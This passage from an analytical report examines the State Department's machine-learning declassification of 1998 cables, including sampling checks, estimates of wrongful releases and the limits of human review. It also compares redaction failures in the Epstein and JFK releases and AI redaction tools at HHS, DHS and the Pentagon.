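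Another possibility is that fewer of the 1998 cables were sensitive. Reviewers had exempted 3.47% of the 1997 cables, while State exempted about 2% of the 1998 cables. If wrongful releases fell in the same proportion, we would expect six or seven disagreements in the sample, and two or fewer would turn up about 4% of the time. That makes the result much less surprising. However, the 2% leaves out any sensitive cables that the classifier released unread, so the share of sensitive cables may have fallen by less than these figures suggest.

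A lower base rate also fails to explain why agreement on the withholdings rose to 86.9%. When sensitive cables are rarer, a larger share of the cables that a classifier flags should be false alarms. If the classifier had separated the two kinds of cable as well as it did in 1997, agreement should have fallen to about 71%. So the classifier must have improved, the cables must have been more clear-cut, or the reviewers must have agreed with the classifier more readily.

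The third explanation is automation bias. None of the department's published accounts states that the checks were blind, and some details suggest that reviewers could see the classifier's decisions. A timeline from the US Department of State includes the step "Model predictions loaded to ADR", and ADR is the module in which reviewers read cables and record their decisions. Stein told the FOIA advisory committee that the department was "folding" the classifier into the reviewers' existing tool, according to the Office of Government Information Services transcript. Charlston writes that reviewers were "confirming" the results. This evidence does not prove that a reviewer checking a release saw its score, and the 187 rejected withholdings show that reviewers did not approve everything.

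How the team arrived at the expected rates is another reason for caution. Stein told the committee that the first few results on the 1997 cables were only 50 to 60% accurate, and that the team kept working on the problem. A classifier that a team has repeatedly adjusted against one year's cables will usually do somewhat worse on the next year's, but this one appeared to do better. The 99.9% is therefore weak evidence that the classifier made fewer errors on the 1998 cables than on the 1997 cables, and much less informative than a blind check of the same size would have been.

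### From 60% to 91%

After the first check, the data scientists retrained the classifier and scored the cables again. The share it confidently released rose from 60% to 91%, and the undecided share fell from 39% to 8%. Stehle and colleagues credit this change to the quality-control check of "just 2.5%" of the decisions.

The improvement is surprisingly large for so few new labels. The team had trained and tested the classifier on over 300,000 cables during the pilot, and the check added 3,014. More than half of those were releases, on which the reviewers nearly always agreed with the classifier, so those labels added little new information.

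Other labels probably helped. According to a note on the poster by Stehle and colleagues, manual review "vastly reduced" the remaining undecided cables. If reviewers read thousands of middle-band cables before the retraining, the classifier could learn from the kind of cable it had trouble classifying.

The team may also have loosened the release threshold. The expected agreement on releases fell from 99.3% to 99.0%, as it would if the department released slightly riskier cables. The poster's diagram shows a release threshold of 0.10 rather than 0.01, but that may just be the illustrative value from State's other slides. The department has not published the thresholds it used after retraining.

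An agency copying State's method would need to know which change mattered most, because better labels can reduce reading without increasing the error rate.

### The misread guidance

In the second check, reviewers agreed with only 58.1% of the 405 withholdings they examined. The team had expected 85%. Stehle and colleagues traced the shortfall to reviewers who had misinterpreted the declassification guidance, and report that the department solved the problem by "reinforcing policy with the reviewers". They don't describe this guidance or give the agreement rate after the correction.

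A reviewer who rejects a withholding wants to release the cable, so the misreading made reviewers too willing to release. There were about 110 more disagreements than expected. If the misreading caused all of the extra ones, the comparison with the classifier may have prevented that many wrongful releases. This is the best evidence in the review that a classifier can expose reviewers' mistakes, as reviewers can expose the classifier's.

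The same misreading may have had the opposite effect on the sample of releases, making the 99.5% agreement too high, because a reviewer who is too willing to release will agree with the classifier when it wrongly releases a cable. That depends on whether the same reviewers checked both groups, and whether anyone reread the sampled releases once the guidance was clear. Stehle and colleagues don't address either point, or report whether anyone revisited the middle-band cables that these reviewers had decided.

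State investigated the check that went worse than expected, but its published accounts describe no investigation of the 99.9% result, which exceeded expectations by more than chance could easily explain. An agency that investigates only disappointing results will tend to miss the mistakes that make its classifier look better than it is.

Some of the rejected withholdings may also have been the classifier's mistakes, and reviewers may have changed their minds because the department had told them they were wrong. To rule this out, someone who had seen neither decision would have had to judge a sample of the disputed cables.

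### How many sensitive cables the classifier released

By the end of the review, State had accepted the classifier's decisions on 80% of the cables. Stehle and colleagues show all of these as releases, because people checked every withholding. People decided the remaining 20%, exempting 2% of the collection and releasing 18%.

The department released about 97,200 cables, 80% of 121,536, from its own control based on the classifier's decisions. The 99.5% agreement rate on the second sample of 2,037 cables means 10 or 11 disagreements. With 10, the 95% interval for the error rate is 0.24% to 0.90%, which corresponds to about 230 to 880 sensitive cables among the 97,200. The best single estimate is about 480.

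Stehle and colleagues summarize the result as an accuracy of 99%, plus or minus 1%, with 95% confidence. An accuracy of 98% would mean over 1,900 wrongful releases, so the sample supports a narrower range than the department claimed.

The estimate of 480 holds only if the sample represents the cables that nobody read and the reviewers judged it correctly. Stehle and colleagues don't specify whether reviewers drew the 2,037 cables from all the releases or only from those that the retrained classifier had added. If they drew only from the added ones, and the earlier releases had the very low error rate found in the first check, the total would be closer to 220. If the sample came from all the releases but reviewers caught only 70% of the sensitive cables in it, the total would be about 680.

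The miss rate looks much less reassuring than the agreement rate. About 2,430 cables, or 2% of the collection, were exempt. If the classifier released another 480 sensitive cables, it missed 480 of 2,910, or 16%. The two ends of the interval give miss rates of 9% and 27%. The miss rate in the 1997 test was 12.8%, but the classifier released only 62% of the cables in that test.

The figures also give a rough estimate of how many reviews the second round saved for each wrongful release it added. After the first scoring, reviewers faced about 50,200 cables: the undecided ones, the withholdings and the sample. They ended up deciding about 24,300, so the second round saved some 26,000 reviews. Taken at face value, the two checks suggest that wrongful releases rose from about 70 to about 480. That is one additional wrongful release for every 60 or so reviews saved, so the extra coverage was worthwhile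 only if avoiding 60 reviews matters more than preventing one wrongful release. Because the first sample contained only one or two errors, this ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If deference hid errors in that sample, the second round added fewer wrongful releases than this estimate implies and saved more reviews for each one.

### Figures that don't match

The classifier confidently released 91% of the cables after retraining, but the department accepted its decision on only 80%. The difference is about 13,400 cables, and the two samples of releases account for 3,624 of them. The rest may be cables that people had already read before the retraining, including the March sample and part of the middle band. The retrained classifier would have scored these confidently, but the final decisions would count as human. Or the 91% may be a share of a smaller pool that excluded the cables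 people had already decided. Either way, reviewers must have read roughly 10,000 to 15,000 cables before the second scoring.

Stein's slides contain smaller discrepancies. One slide puts confident decisions at 63% of the 1998 cables, but the counts on another give 61%. The 63% figure appears to come from the 1997 test. The slides also describe the 3,014 quality-control cables as coming "out of 76,820", although the classifier had made only 74,318 confident decisions.

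The department's claims about accuracy vary more:

- Altamirano Rayo told the advisory committee that the classifier reached about 96% agreement with reviewers, a figure that Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing* repeated. No agreement rate on her slide matches it. The closest number there is 96.53%, which is how often one would be right by releasing every cable unread.
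- Stein's slides give 97 to 99%. Speaking in October 2023, he gave 97%, as Federal News Network reported.
- Charlston gives 99.29%, which covers only the confident releases. For all confident decisions, the same test produced 98.97%.

All of these figures describe the 1997 test, not the 1998 review. They also measure how often the classifier agreed with reviewers. Federal News Network described the model as "97% as accurate as humans", which is a different claim. Supporting it would require comparing both the classifier and the reviewers with a correct answer that came from neither.

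### Cost and time saved

The tool cost about $400,000 to develop and train, according to Federal News Network, or about $4 for each of the 97,200 cables that the classifier released in its first year of use without anyone having to read them. If reading a cable takes five minutes, the classifier saved about 8,100 hours, and it paid for itself within the year if a reviewer's time costs the department at least $49 an hour. This leaves out the cost of running the system and retraining it each year, for which the department has published no figure.

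Estimates of the time saved vary with their date. In October 2023, Charlston put the saving in labor at over 60%, even after counting the data scientists' time. The Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department* also gives about 60%, or half a year's work. Stehle and colleagues, writing after the review was complete, give over 80% and an annual cycle of 20 weeks. These percentages are close to the share of cables that the classifier decided at each stage. The actual saving in hours was probably smaller than that share, because the cables left to reviewers were the hardest and slowest to read.

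Stein told the committee that staffing levels had stayed the same and that reviewers had used the time saved to take on stalled tasks. In FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*, an article underwritten by Microsoft, he projected "millions of dollars in cost avoidance" over several years, but the article includes no calculation. He was referring to money that State would otherwise have had to request.

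### Publication and later years

The program released its first cables, a few dozen from late 1997, in September 2023, according to the US Department of State's timeline. They included a report on quarrels within the Bulgarian Socialist Party and a summary of Secretary of State Madeleine Albright's meeting with Nelson Mandela. Federal News Network quotes Stein calling this the first proactive disclosure of its kind to use machine learning. But the pilot ran alongside the ordinary review, so reviewers had also decided on every 1997 cable themselves. These cables therefore don't show what the classifier would release without human review.

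In its *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025), published that March, the State Department said it was still posting cables from 1997 and promised to post those from 1999. The report doesn't mention posting any from 1998. Stein had told the committee that staff would do a final check for personal information and other legally protected material before posting cables, which gives them one more chance to catch a mistake.

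The department counted 450,000 cables as "reviewed by AI" by June 2024, a figure that the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024) repeats without a breakdown. It is hard to read as a count of live decisions, because the 1997 test set and the 1998 collection total just under 200,000 cables. The 1999 cables would have to number about 250,000, twice as many as in 1998, to make up the difference. The total may include cables from later years or the ones used for training, and in either case it isn't the number of cables that the department released without reading them.

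State reviewed the 1999 cables with the classifier in 2024. The 2025 report still calls this a "pilot program", although Charlston had written in 2023 that it was no longer a pilot. The report gives no sample sizes, agreement rates or thresholds for the 1999 cables. In December 2024, Timothy Kootz, then responsible for the program, told the department's historical advisory committee that about 3% of cables had been exempted or referred to another agency. The Office of the Historian's minutes, *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 9-10, 2024* (2024), also record a plan to "open the floodgates" on records from 1997 onward.

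Progress beyond cables has been slower. By June 2024, the department was testing the method on files such as memos and refining a separate model for them. Kirby had already told the FOIA committee that files posed difficulties, and expected email to be much harder. In March 2025, the department was still exploring how to apply the model to records other than cables.

Stein told the FOIA committee that the classifier was also not very successful at recognizing which cables had to be referred to other agencies, because it had far fewer examples to learn from. The team was improving a separate referral model in June 2024 but has published no results for it. Powers's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026) covers only the referrals that other agencies send to State, so it doesn't help the classifier find the CIA's or the Pentagon's information in State's own cables.

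No public account of the classifier's performance appears to be newer than the March 2025 report. The historical advisory committee's meetings had been a regular source of news, but the committee canceled its September and December 2025 meetings, according to PolicyRisk's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025). Dillon Bergin has asked the department for its internal audits and safety assessments of the program in a public records request, *Auditing and testing of artificial intelligence FOIA programs*. Those documents, if they exist, could show whether the checks were blind and which thresholds State used after retraining.

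## Errors that thresholds and samples miss

The second sample of 1998 cables suggested that the State Department's classifier had released about 480 sensitive cables. But the agreement rate of 99.5% would be the same whether or not ten of those cables named living sources.

### Rare errors that do serious harm

Suppose that 20 of 100,000 confident releases would do serious harm. A random sample of 1,500 misses any one of them with a probability of 98.5%, so

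chance of including at least one = 1 − 0.985²⁰ = 26%

If reviewers recognize only 70% of such documents, the chance of catching one is 19%. The agency would have to read about 13,900 releases for a 95% chance of drawing at least one, and 99.7% of the batch for a 95% chance of drawing all 20. Random sampling can show that errors are uncommon, but it is a poor way to find the few most serious ones.

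An agency can account for harm by weighting each kind of error. For example, it might treat a minor wrongful release as being as bad as 10 reviews and a grave one as bad as 10,000, though these numbers are hypothetical.

| 100,000 releases | Minor errors | Grave errors | Error rate | Weighted harm, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 180 | 20 | 0.20% | 201,800 |
| Classifier B | 295 | 5 | 0.30% | 52,950 |

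Classifier B makes 50 percent more errors than A but causes about a quarter as much harm. A would usually look better in a sample of 1,500, because the sample would contain about three of A's errors and four or five of B's, and probably no grave errors from either.

Weighting the sample's errors doesn't solve this. Each sampled document represents about 67 releases. If the sample from classifier A contains no grave error, the estimated harm is around 1,800 reviews, less than a hundredth of the true figure. If it contains one, the estimate is about 668,000, more than three times the true figure. The agency therefore needs other ways to look for grave errors, and the weights are most useful for deciding where to look.

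The Justice Department's release of its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein shows how little an error rate can convey. A November 2025 law required the department to publish the files but let it protect victims' identities. By January 30, 2026, it had published nearly 3.5 million pages. Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, called the redaction errors sporadic, according to ABC7's *Justice Department says it's taken down Epstein-related files*. CBS News' *Justice Department watchdog launches probe into compliance with Epstein files law* reports that the department had taken down more than 47,000 files, with about 65,500 pages, by late February. That is about 2% of the published pages, and some may have been taken down for reasons other than redaction errors.

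Lawyers told a judge that redaction errors in the Epstein files had turned the lives of nearly 100 victims "upside down", according to Fortune (2026). One woman received death threats after 51 entries exposed her private banking details, according to The Standard's *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files*. Those 51 entries hardly change the average error rate across millions of pages.

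### Errors that come in clusters

Suppose the system missed 200 sensitive documents in the batch of 100,000, and all of them mention the same source by a code word missing from the training set. A sample of 1,500 would contain about three of them, and the agreement rate would be 99.8%, just as if the errors were unrelated. But the agency should respond differently. Correcting three unrelated errors leaves the other 197 in place, whereas one search for a shared code word can find nearly all of them.

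Random samples are fairly good at detecting large clusters of errors. A sample of 1,500 documents has a 53% chance of including at least one from a cluster of 50, 78% for a cluster of 100, and 95% for a cluster of 200. But sampling a document from the cluster helps only if reviewers recognize the error and somebody asks what the errors have in common.

Reviewers must also draw each document in the sample individually. Suppose the 100,000 releases fill 100 boxes, and all 200 errors are in one of them. If reviewers pick 15 boxes at random and read 100 documents from each, they again read 1,500 documents, but they have an 85% chance of missing the bad box.

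Past declassification failures were often this uneven. In 1999, the Department of Energy began rereading records that other agencies had already opened to the public at the National Archives, looking for two categories of nuclear secrets. Restricted Data covers such things as weapon design and naval reactors. Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name, covers the military use of nuclear weapons, including stockpile sizes and storage sites.

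The results for four batches come from Aftergood (2006), the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006), an earlier Department of Energy report on microfilm, and the Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007).

| Batch | Pages checked | Pages with nuclear secrets | Share |
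|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2005 | over 150,000 | 115 | 0.08% |
| Reported in 2006 | over 465,000 | 736 | 0.16% |
| Microfilm | 2,591,400 | 9 | 0.0003% |
| Reported in 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 0.03% |

The worst batch had more than 400 times the error rate of the best. Errors were also concentrated within batches. The 1,193 pages in the last row came from 515 documents in seven file series, and one series of Army records from 1965 accounted for 137 of them. Aftergood notes that the most common mistake, "as in the past", concerned the locations of old weapons depots, so reviewers kept misjudging the same subject.

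Human reviewers at the State Department and the National Archives released the 515 documents by mistake. The Department of Energy thought that incorrect classification markings on 307 of them might have contributed to the errors, and it did not blame software.

### Secrets spread over several documents

Released documents can together reveal a secret even when the decision on each one is correct. Suppose one cable says that an unnamed source works at a particular ministry and once studied in Lyon, which is true of 20 of the ministry's 400 officials. Another says that the source was in Geneva in the second week of May, which is also true of 20. If the two facts are unrelated, only about one official fits both (400 × 1/20 × 1/20).

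Two cables can each be harmless alone but reveal sensitive information when read together. The classifier gives each a low sensitivity score, and a reviewer who sees only one rightly agrees. A random sample of 1,500 from 100,000 documents has only about one chance in 4,400 of including both, and even then they may go to different reviewers. Checking every pair is impractical because 100,000 documents form about five billion pairs. The information that makes a cable sensitive may also be in a newspaper or an earlier release.

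To keep victims from being identified indirectly, the Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026) told reviewers to black out the names of victims' relatives and associates, and details of when and where a victim had studied or worked. But a reviewer can apply such a rule only after realizing that a detail points to a victim, and the evidence for that may be in another file. The protocol also told reviewers to judge an email and its attachments separately when deciding whether the law covered them.

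Near-identical copies create a similar problem. If reviewers black out a name correctly in 95% of copies and their mistakes are unrelated, an email with ten copies has a 40% chance of exposing the name at least once. Anyone who compares the copies can then fill in the name in the others. The Justice Department warned Congress that duplicates and partial duplicates would probably lead to inconsistent redactions.

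An agency can reduce both risks by making one decision for all copies of a document and having one reviewer read everything that concerns a protected person. For cables, this means grouping documents by source or event before release, and including earlier releases in the groups. Grouping can only connect documents that the software or a person has identified as related.

### Mistakes the whole office shares

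If everyone in an office wrongly believes that a certain kind of document is harmless, a classifier trained on their decisions will release it, and the staff who check the quality-control sample will agree. Souza and colleagues point out that the consistency of the human decisions limits how accurate the classifier can be.

Planted test documents cover only known kinds of sensitivity, so they don't reveal errors of a kind reviewers don't know to look for. Suppose an agency releases 100,000 documents, of which 200 are sensitive, and nobody in the office would recognize 80 of those. Reviewers catch 70% of the other 120, and a test with planted documents correctly measures that rate. After correcting for it, the agency will estimate 120 errors on average and still miss the other 80.

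The Department of Energy's findings contain a likely example. Two of the seven file series were State Department records that State had declassified itself. They held 156 documents with nuclear secrets, 144 of which had incorrect markings. A second State reviewer would have seen the same markings and might well have trusted them too, as might a classifier that used markings as a feature. Recognizing the problem took people who knew what a "tamper" is in a nuclear weapon.

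### Searching for names and numbers

Unlike a random sample, a search covers every document. It can find any name, number or code word that somebody has thought to list, as long as the text is readable and the spelling matches.

For the Epstein files, more than 500 people did the first review, and 40 specialized lawyers then checked a sample of their work, according to the Department of Justice's letter to Congress, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026). For most material under a court order in New York, federal prosecutors also read every document in which a search had found a known victim's name, all documents in certain sensitive categories, and a random sample of the rest.

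Even so, the published files contained victims' names and faces, nude photographs, and bank account and Social Security numbers, as the South China Morning Post reported. The department's own protocol points to some weaknesses in the process. The review software highlighted listed names, but it could miss misspellings and didn't work on spreadsheets or image files. The list also changed during the review as victims' lawyers supplied more names. A name added late could remain in documents already reviewed unless someone searched them again.

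Time pressure may have led to more errors. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ's Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by 'Very Rocky Start'* (2026), reviewers in one division had to read 1,000 pages a day, and more than two-thirds of the 232 assigned there missed that quota. In an eight-hour day, the quota allows about 29 seconds per page.

Both people and software appear to have been at fault. The Daily Beast's *Trump's DOJ Scrambles to Take Back Epstein Files* reports that the department told two judges the causes included "technical or human error", but the department gave no breakdown. According to PBS, the victims' lawyers argued that incompetence alone couldn't explain failures on this scale, because the task was simply to redact known names. Hindustan Times' *GOP-led House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* reports that in November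 2026 the Republican-led committee also blamed "deficient redactions" for exposing victims. An audit by the department's inspector general may reveal more about the causes. Despite these failures, searches did keep the names they caught from becoming public.

An even simpler search might have limited the damage in March 2025, when the National Archives posted more than 63,000 pages about the assassination of President Kennedy. The release exposed personal information that earlier versions had blacked out, according to ABC News' *A dump of JFK-related records reveals past CIA secrets*. This included the Social Security numbers of more than 200 former congressional staffers (Washington Examiner, *Former congressional staffers' social security numbers leaked in JFK files*, 2025). Davisson told Congress that the National Archives itself treats Social Security numbers as exempt from disclosure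 (*Testimony of John Davisson*, 2025).

These numbers have a fixed format, so a program can search for them, although it may miss some on poorly scanned pages. Earlier reviewers had already marked the places to check. But officials did not start screening the records for exposed numbers until the day after the release, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

People were at fault at least for removing the redactions and publishing before that screening. Joseph diGenova, a lawyer whose information was exposed, blamed "incompetent people doing the reviewing" rather than haste in The Journal's *People named in JFK assassination documents are not happy* (2025). Whether software also failed is unclear. In June 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said that AI tools had sped up the release of files on the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy by replacing human review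 of every page. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025), she also said that the tools could look for material sensitive to living relatives, but she did not specify whether they had screened the pages with the Social Security numbers.

### Looking for documents that don't fit

Outlier detection flags documents that differ from the training set, such as cables on a new subject or with an unusual mix of words. It can catch unfamiliar documents with misleadingly low scores, but not a sensitive travel booking that looks routine. No published test seems to measure how many wrongful releases it finds in government records.

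Better evidence exists for a related method, which looks for conflicts between a classifier's score and a human decision. Souza and colleagues examined cables from the 1970s that the database listed as unclassified but that their program rated most likely to be classified. They found hundreds of database errors, where the cable's text showed it had originally been confidential. Other cables had reached the State Department as secret, and someone had then forwarded them to another post as unclassified. One of these reported Lebanese Christian leaders' views on ceasefire talks with the Palestine Liberation Organization.

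Officials had also left unclassified some cables that experts with security clearances judged to have been highly sensitive at the time. In one, a confidential informant told US diplomats in Cyprus about the kidnapping of the president's son.

This shows that a classifier can find mistakes in decisions people have already made. Souza and colleagues don't report how many cables they had to read to find them, so the amount of reading per error is unknown. The method also can't check a classifier's own releases, since those all have low scores by definition. For that, the agency would need a second classifier that works differently, such as one that counts words if the first uses embeddings. Reviewers could then read the releases that the second one scores high. However, if both classifiers learned from the same labels, they would share the reviewers' blind spots.

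### Specialists and other agencies

In a targeted check, a specialist reads the releases most likely to contain grave errors. Suppose 20 of 100,000 releases would do serious harm, and a search for intelligence contacts picks out 2,000 releases that include 15 of those 20. Reading all 2,000 could catch all 15, while a random sample of 1,500 from the full set would contain an average of 0.3 of the 20. The result depends on searching for the right subject.

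The Department of Energy's program is the strongest evidence that outside specialists catch errors an agency's own reviewers miss. Its reviewers found errors that other agencies had made on a subject those agencies knew less well. According to the department's first report, the mistakes known before the program's first batches came from a handful of file series, so checking whole series made sense.

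At a minute per page, this kind of check would have taken about 67,000 hours for the 4,031,160 pages in the 2007 report, or 130 hours for each document found. After a report showed an error rate below a thousandth of a percent, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) argued that such a rate might be acceptable if the aim was to manage risk. It criticized the program for treating any release as unacceptable, "no matter how outdated or innocuous", while the searches disrupted access to historical records.

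The Department of Energy replies, in effect, that old weapon designs can be especially useful to a country building its first bomb because they are often simpler. That is a good reason to search for designs, but it doesn't apply to every old storage depot. According to the 2007 report, 339 pages held Restricted Data and 854 held Formerly Restricted Data. An agency could save much of the labor by having specialists sample each file series and then read in full only the series where they find a serious error. They would catch most large clusters of errors but miss many isolated pages.

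The department also found these errors after the records were open and then withdrew the records from public access, which would be too late for cables posted online. Agreements between agencies to refer fewer documents to one another save work, but they also reduce the number of checks by outside specialists before release.

### Delay and outside readers

Waiting before publication gives the agency time to run searches, consult specialists and hear from people whom the documents concern, though it finds no errors by itself. No study seems to have measured how many wrongful releases a delay prevents, but the JFK case shows the potential benefit, since the screening started one day too late. State could delay posting cables even when its 25-year deadline is close, because declassifying a record doesn't require putting it online the same day. However, readers would have to wait for documents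 that are nearly all harmless.

Outside readers can recognize identifying details that no reviewer would. A victim may recognize her own school, former employer or photograph even when her name is missing. ABC7 reported that after the main Epstein release, the Justice Department took down nearly all the material that victims or their lawyers had identified, along with a "substantial number" of documents it found itself. Reports from victims help, but only after the exposure, and they leave victims to search for their own private information.

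Outside reports are much less dependable for state secrets. A source abroad may never see the cable or may be afraid to complain, and a foreign intelligence service that identifies the source has good reason to keep quiet. An agency therefore shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its releases were safe.

Appeals reveal the opposite error, in which an agency withholds documents it should have released. The National Security Archive's *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023) reports that agencies release more information in roughly a third of appeals, and that an independent interagency panel overrules their declassification decisions 70% of the time. This is good evidence that appeals correct many unnecessary withholdings, but appealed cases aren't representative, so the 70% rate can't be applied to all withholdings.

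## How other agencies divide the work, and the rules they follow

State's classifier can release a cable that nobody has read. Most of the AI tools that other US agencies use or plan to use for FOIA requests instead propose passages to black out, and an employee accepts or rejects the proposals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is testing such a system, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), plans to use one. CBP also has software that can sort documents into relevant and irrelevant by itself. In October 2026, the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI tools for deciding what to classify.

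The table compares these systems by what the software may decide alone, which outcomes it decides on or proposes, how many of those decisions and proposals people check, and what the agency has published about the results.

| System | Decides alone | Direction | Checked by people | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, 1998 cables | Whether State releases a cable | Release | 2,037 releases in the second check, and every withholding | Sample sizes, agreement rates, some thresholds |
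| HHS redaction pilot | Nothing, according to HHS | Proposes withholding | Every suggestion | Page counts and an error rate of "<5%" |
| CBP redaction tool | Nothing, according to the plan | Proposes withholding | Every case | None known |
| CBP relevance software | Whether a document answers a request | Either | Unknown | None known |
| Pentagon classification pilot | Not yet clear | Either | Unknown | None known |

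### Suggested redactions at Health and Human Services

HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* describes a system that works on passages instead of scoring whole documents. MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews* explains that "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The software finds duplicate records, helps judge which records answer the request, and proposes redactions with a reason for each. Analysts then review the suggestions. HHS presented the pilot in November 2026, when it also merged its FOIA programs into one.

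In one test, the software processed 13,089 pages in 8 hours and 4 minutes and applied 148,813 redactions, about 11 per page. HHS contrasts this with the many days that human reviewers would have needed. But the eight hours cover only the software's work. An analyst who spent five seconds checking each redaction would need another 207 hours, or about 26 working days. Without the software, reading the pages at a minute each would take 218 hours, plus the time to mark the redactions by hand. The software therefore saves analysts most of the marking, but it saves them much of the reading only if they approve suggestions in batches or at a glance, which makes their approval a weaker safeguard.

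HHS reports that the software missed no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers on the pages people checked, but doesn't say how many pages they checked. If reviewers checked 100 pages at random and found no misses, then by the rule of three the software could still have missed something on up to 3% of the pages, or about 390 in this test. If they checked 1,000, the limit would be about 39.

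This check couldn't detect needless redactions either, so software that blacked out every word would have passed it. Eleven redactions per page isn't necessarily excessive, since a list of patients might need more, but HHS has published no figure for redactions that the law didn't justify.

The department puts the error rate so far at under 5%, without a sample size or a definition of an error. The definition matters a great deal. If the 5% limit applied to this test, it could mean any of the following:

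| An error is | Total in the test | 5% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong redaction | 148,813 | about 7,440 |
| A page with a mistake | 13,089 | about 650 |
| A document with a mistake | 1,102 | about 55 |

It is also unclear whether HHS counted mistakes before or after analysts corrected them. A sample could settle much of this. Suppose a reviewer who hadn't seen the software's reasons checked 600 randomly chosen redactions and found 30 unjustified. The estimated share of unjustified redactions would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 7.1%, or roughly 5,000 to 10,500 redactions in the test. To measure misses, the reviewer would have to read complete pages, because a list of suggested redactions doesn't include the passages the software missed.

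The other published tests measure speed. The software handled 44,811 pages in 19 hours and 16 minutes, and a spreadsheet of 17,457 cells in two and a half minutes. Another spreadsheet, with 231,457 cells, took "a few days", though it would have taken 33 minutes at the speed of the smaller one. Some cells in these tests held narratives of more than 1,100 words, which may explain the difference. An agency that bought such a system because of the fastest test could be badly disappointed.

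### Homeland Security's plan

According to Engadget, DHS planned to use AI on more than 10% of its FOIA requests, or about 100,000 to 140,000, by the end of September 2026. The plan includes CBP's Google tool, whose suggestions employees would review case by case. Other agencies use AI for narrower tasks. The Interior Department has Microsoft tools that look for communications between lawyers and clients. The Justice Department uses Veritone products, according to *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026), and Engadget reports that it uses them to redact video.

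The volume of FOIA requests explains the interest in AI tools. DHS received more than a million requests in fiscal 2025 and processed nearly as many, but the number still pending rose from 221,068 to 245,572, FedScoop reported. The department has since announced plans to hire the consulting firm Deloitte to supply FOIA software with AI features. At a DHS event for FOIA software vendors, nearly 85% of the roughly 40 companies promoted AI tools.

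At this scale, "an employee reviews each case" can mean very different amounts of work. If the tool handled 120,000 requests and employees spent ten minutes on each, the review would take 20,000 hours, about a year's work for ten people. At an hour each, it would take 60 people. Ten minutes may be enough to look over the proposed redactions in a short file, but not to read a long one for names the software missed.

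### Whether the tools will increase secrecy

Yildirim cites a Washington Post investigation in which a FOIA expert at the University of Florida warned that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy". Part of the concern is that a tool trained on old redactions will learn to withhold too much. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that redaction involves nuanced, disputed legal questions for which AI is "simply not ready".

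Critics also doubt that enough people remain to correct the software. More than 600 government information specialists, the job category for FOIA staff, have left the federal government since the start of the second Trump administration, nearly 100 of them from DHS. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said these losses limit how carefully the remaining staff, who are under pressure to be efficient, can check an AI's work. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AI and FOIA* calls it a "historic mistake" to cut so many people and hope that generative AI will make up the difference.

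The agencies respond that people still make the decisions and that the public will get its records sooner. HHS says the software leaves analysts more time for difficult judgments, and it promises to publish more records without waiting for requests. The argument for speed has merit, because the public can't read a document in a backlog any more than one that is completely blacked out. Suppose an office answers 1,000 requests a year and releases 100 passages in each. If software let the office answer 1,500 requests but caused it to withhold 10 more passages in each, it would release 135,000 passages a year instead of 100,000.

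But the gain and the loss may fall on different people. The 500 additional requesters get an answer, while the other 1,000 get less than they otherwise would, and the missing passages may be the ones they wanted most. The total also counts all passages equally, but needless redactions are unlikely to be random if officials have habitually protected embarrassing advice more than routine statistics.

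Analysts also have an incentive to accept doubtful redactions. An unredacted name can harm someone and cause a scandal, as in the Epstein files, while few readers can tell whether a redaction was necessary. Human approval is therefore a better safeguard against missed redactions than against excessive ones, provided that analysts read the whole page.

Appeals could provide some evidence about who is right. If DHS recorded which requests the AI had handled, it could compare how often appeals led to further releases for requests handled with and without the software. The comparison could mislead, because the department might give the software easier requests. Without these figures, neither side can show whether the tools have increased or reduced secrecy.

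### Software that decides which records are relevant

Before redacting a document, an agency has to decide whether it answers the request. CBP's FOIA division uses RelativityOne, a document-review platform of the kind lawyers use in lawsuits. FedScoop found that a 2024 DHS privacy document describes a feature that "learns" from reviewers' decisions and can then "independently" tag documents as relevant or not. DHS's public list of AI tools describes the platform only as a knowledge retrieval system.

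Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the list leaves out the capability most likely to need stricter oversight. His objection is strong, because a decision that a document is irrelevant is harder for a requester to challenge than a redaction. The requester can see a redaction, and the agency has to name the exemption it relied on, but the reply doesn't mention documents that the software tagged as irrelevant. The requester can complain that the search was inadequate, but usually doesn't know what is missing.

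An elusion test on the documents the software rejects would show how much requesters lose this way. The DHS list does not describe how CBP checks the software, so CBP may run such tests, or employees may confirm every tag.

### The Pentagon's classification pilot

In a memo dated October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. ExecutiveGov reports that a limited version must be in use within 180 days, or by April 3, 2027. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout was under way.

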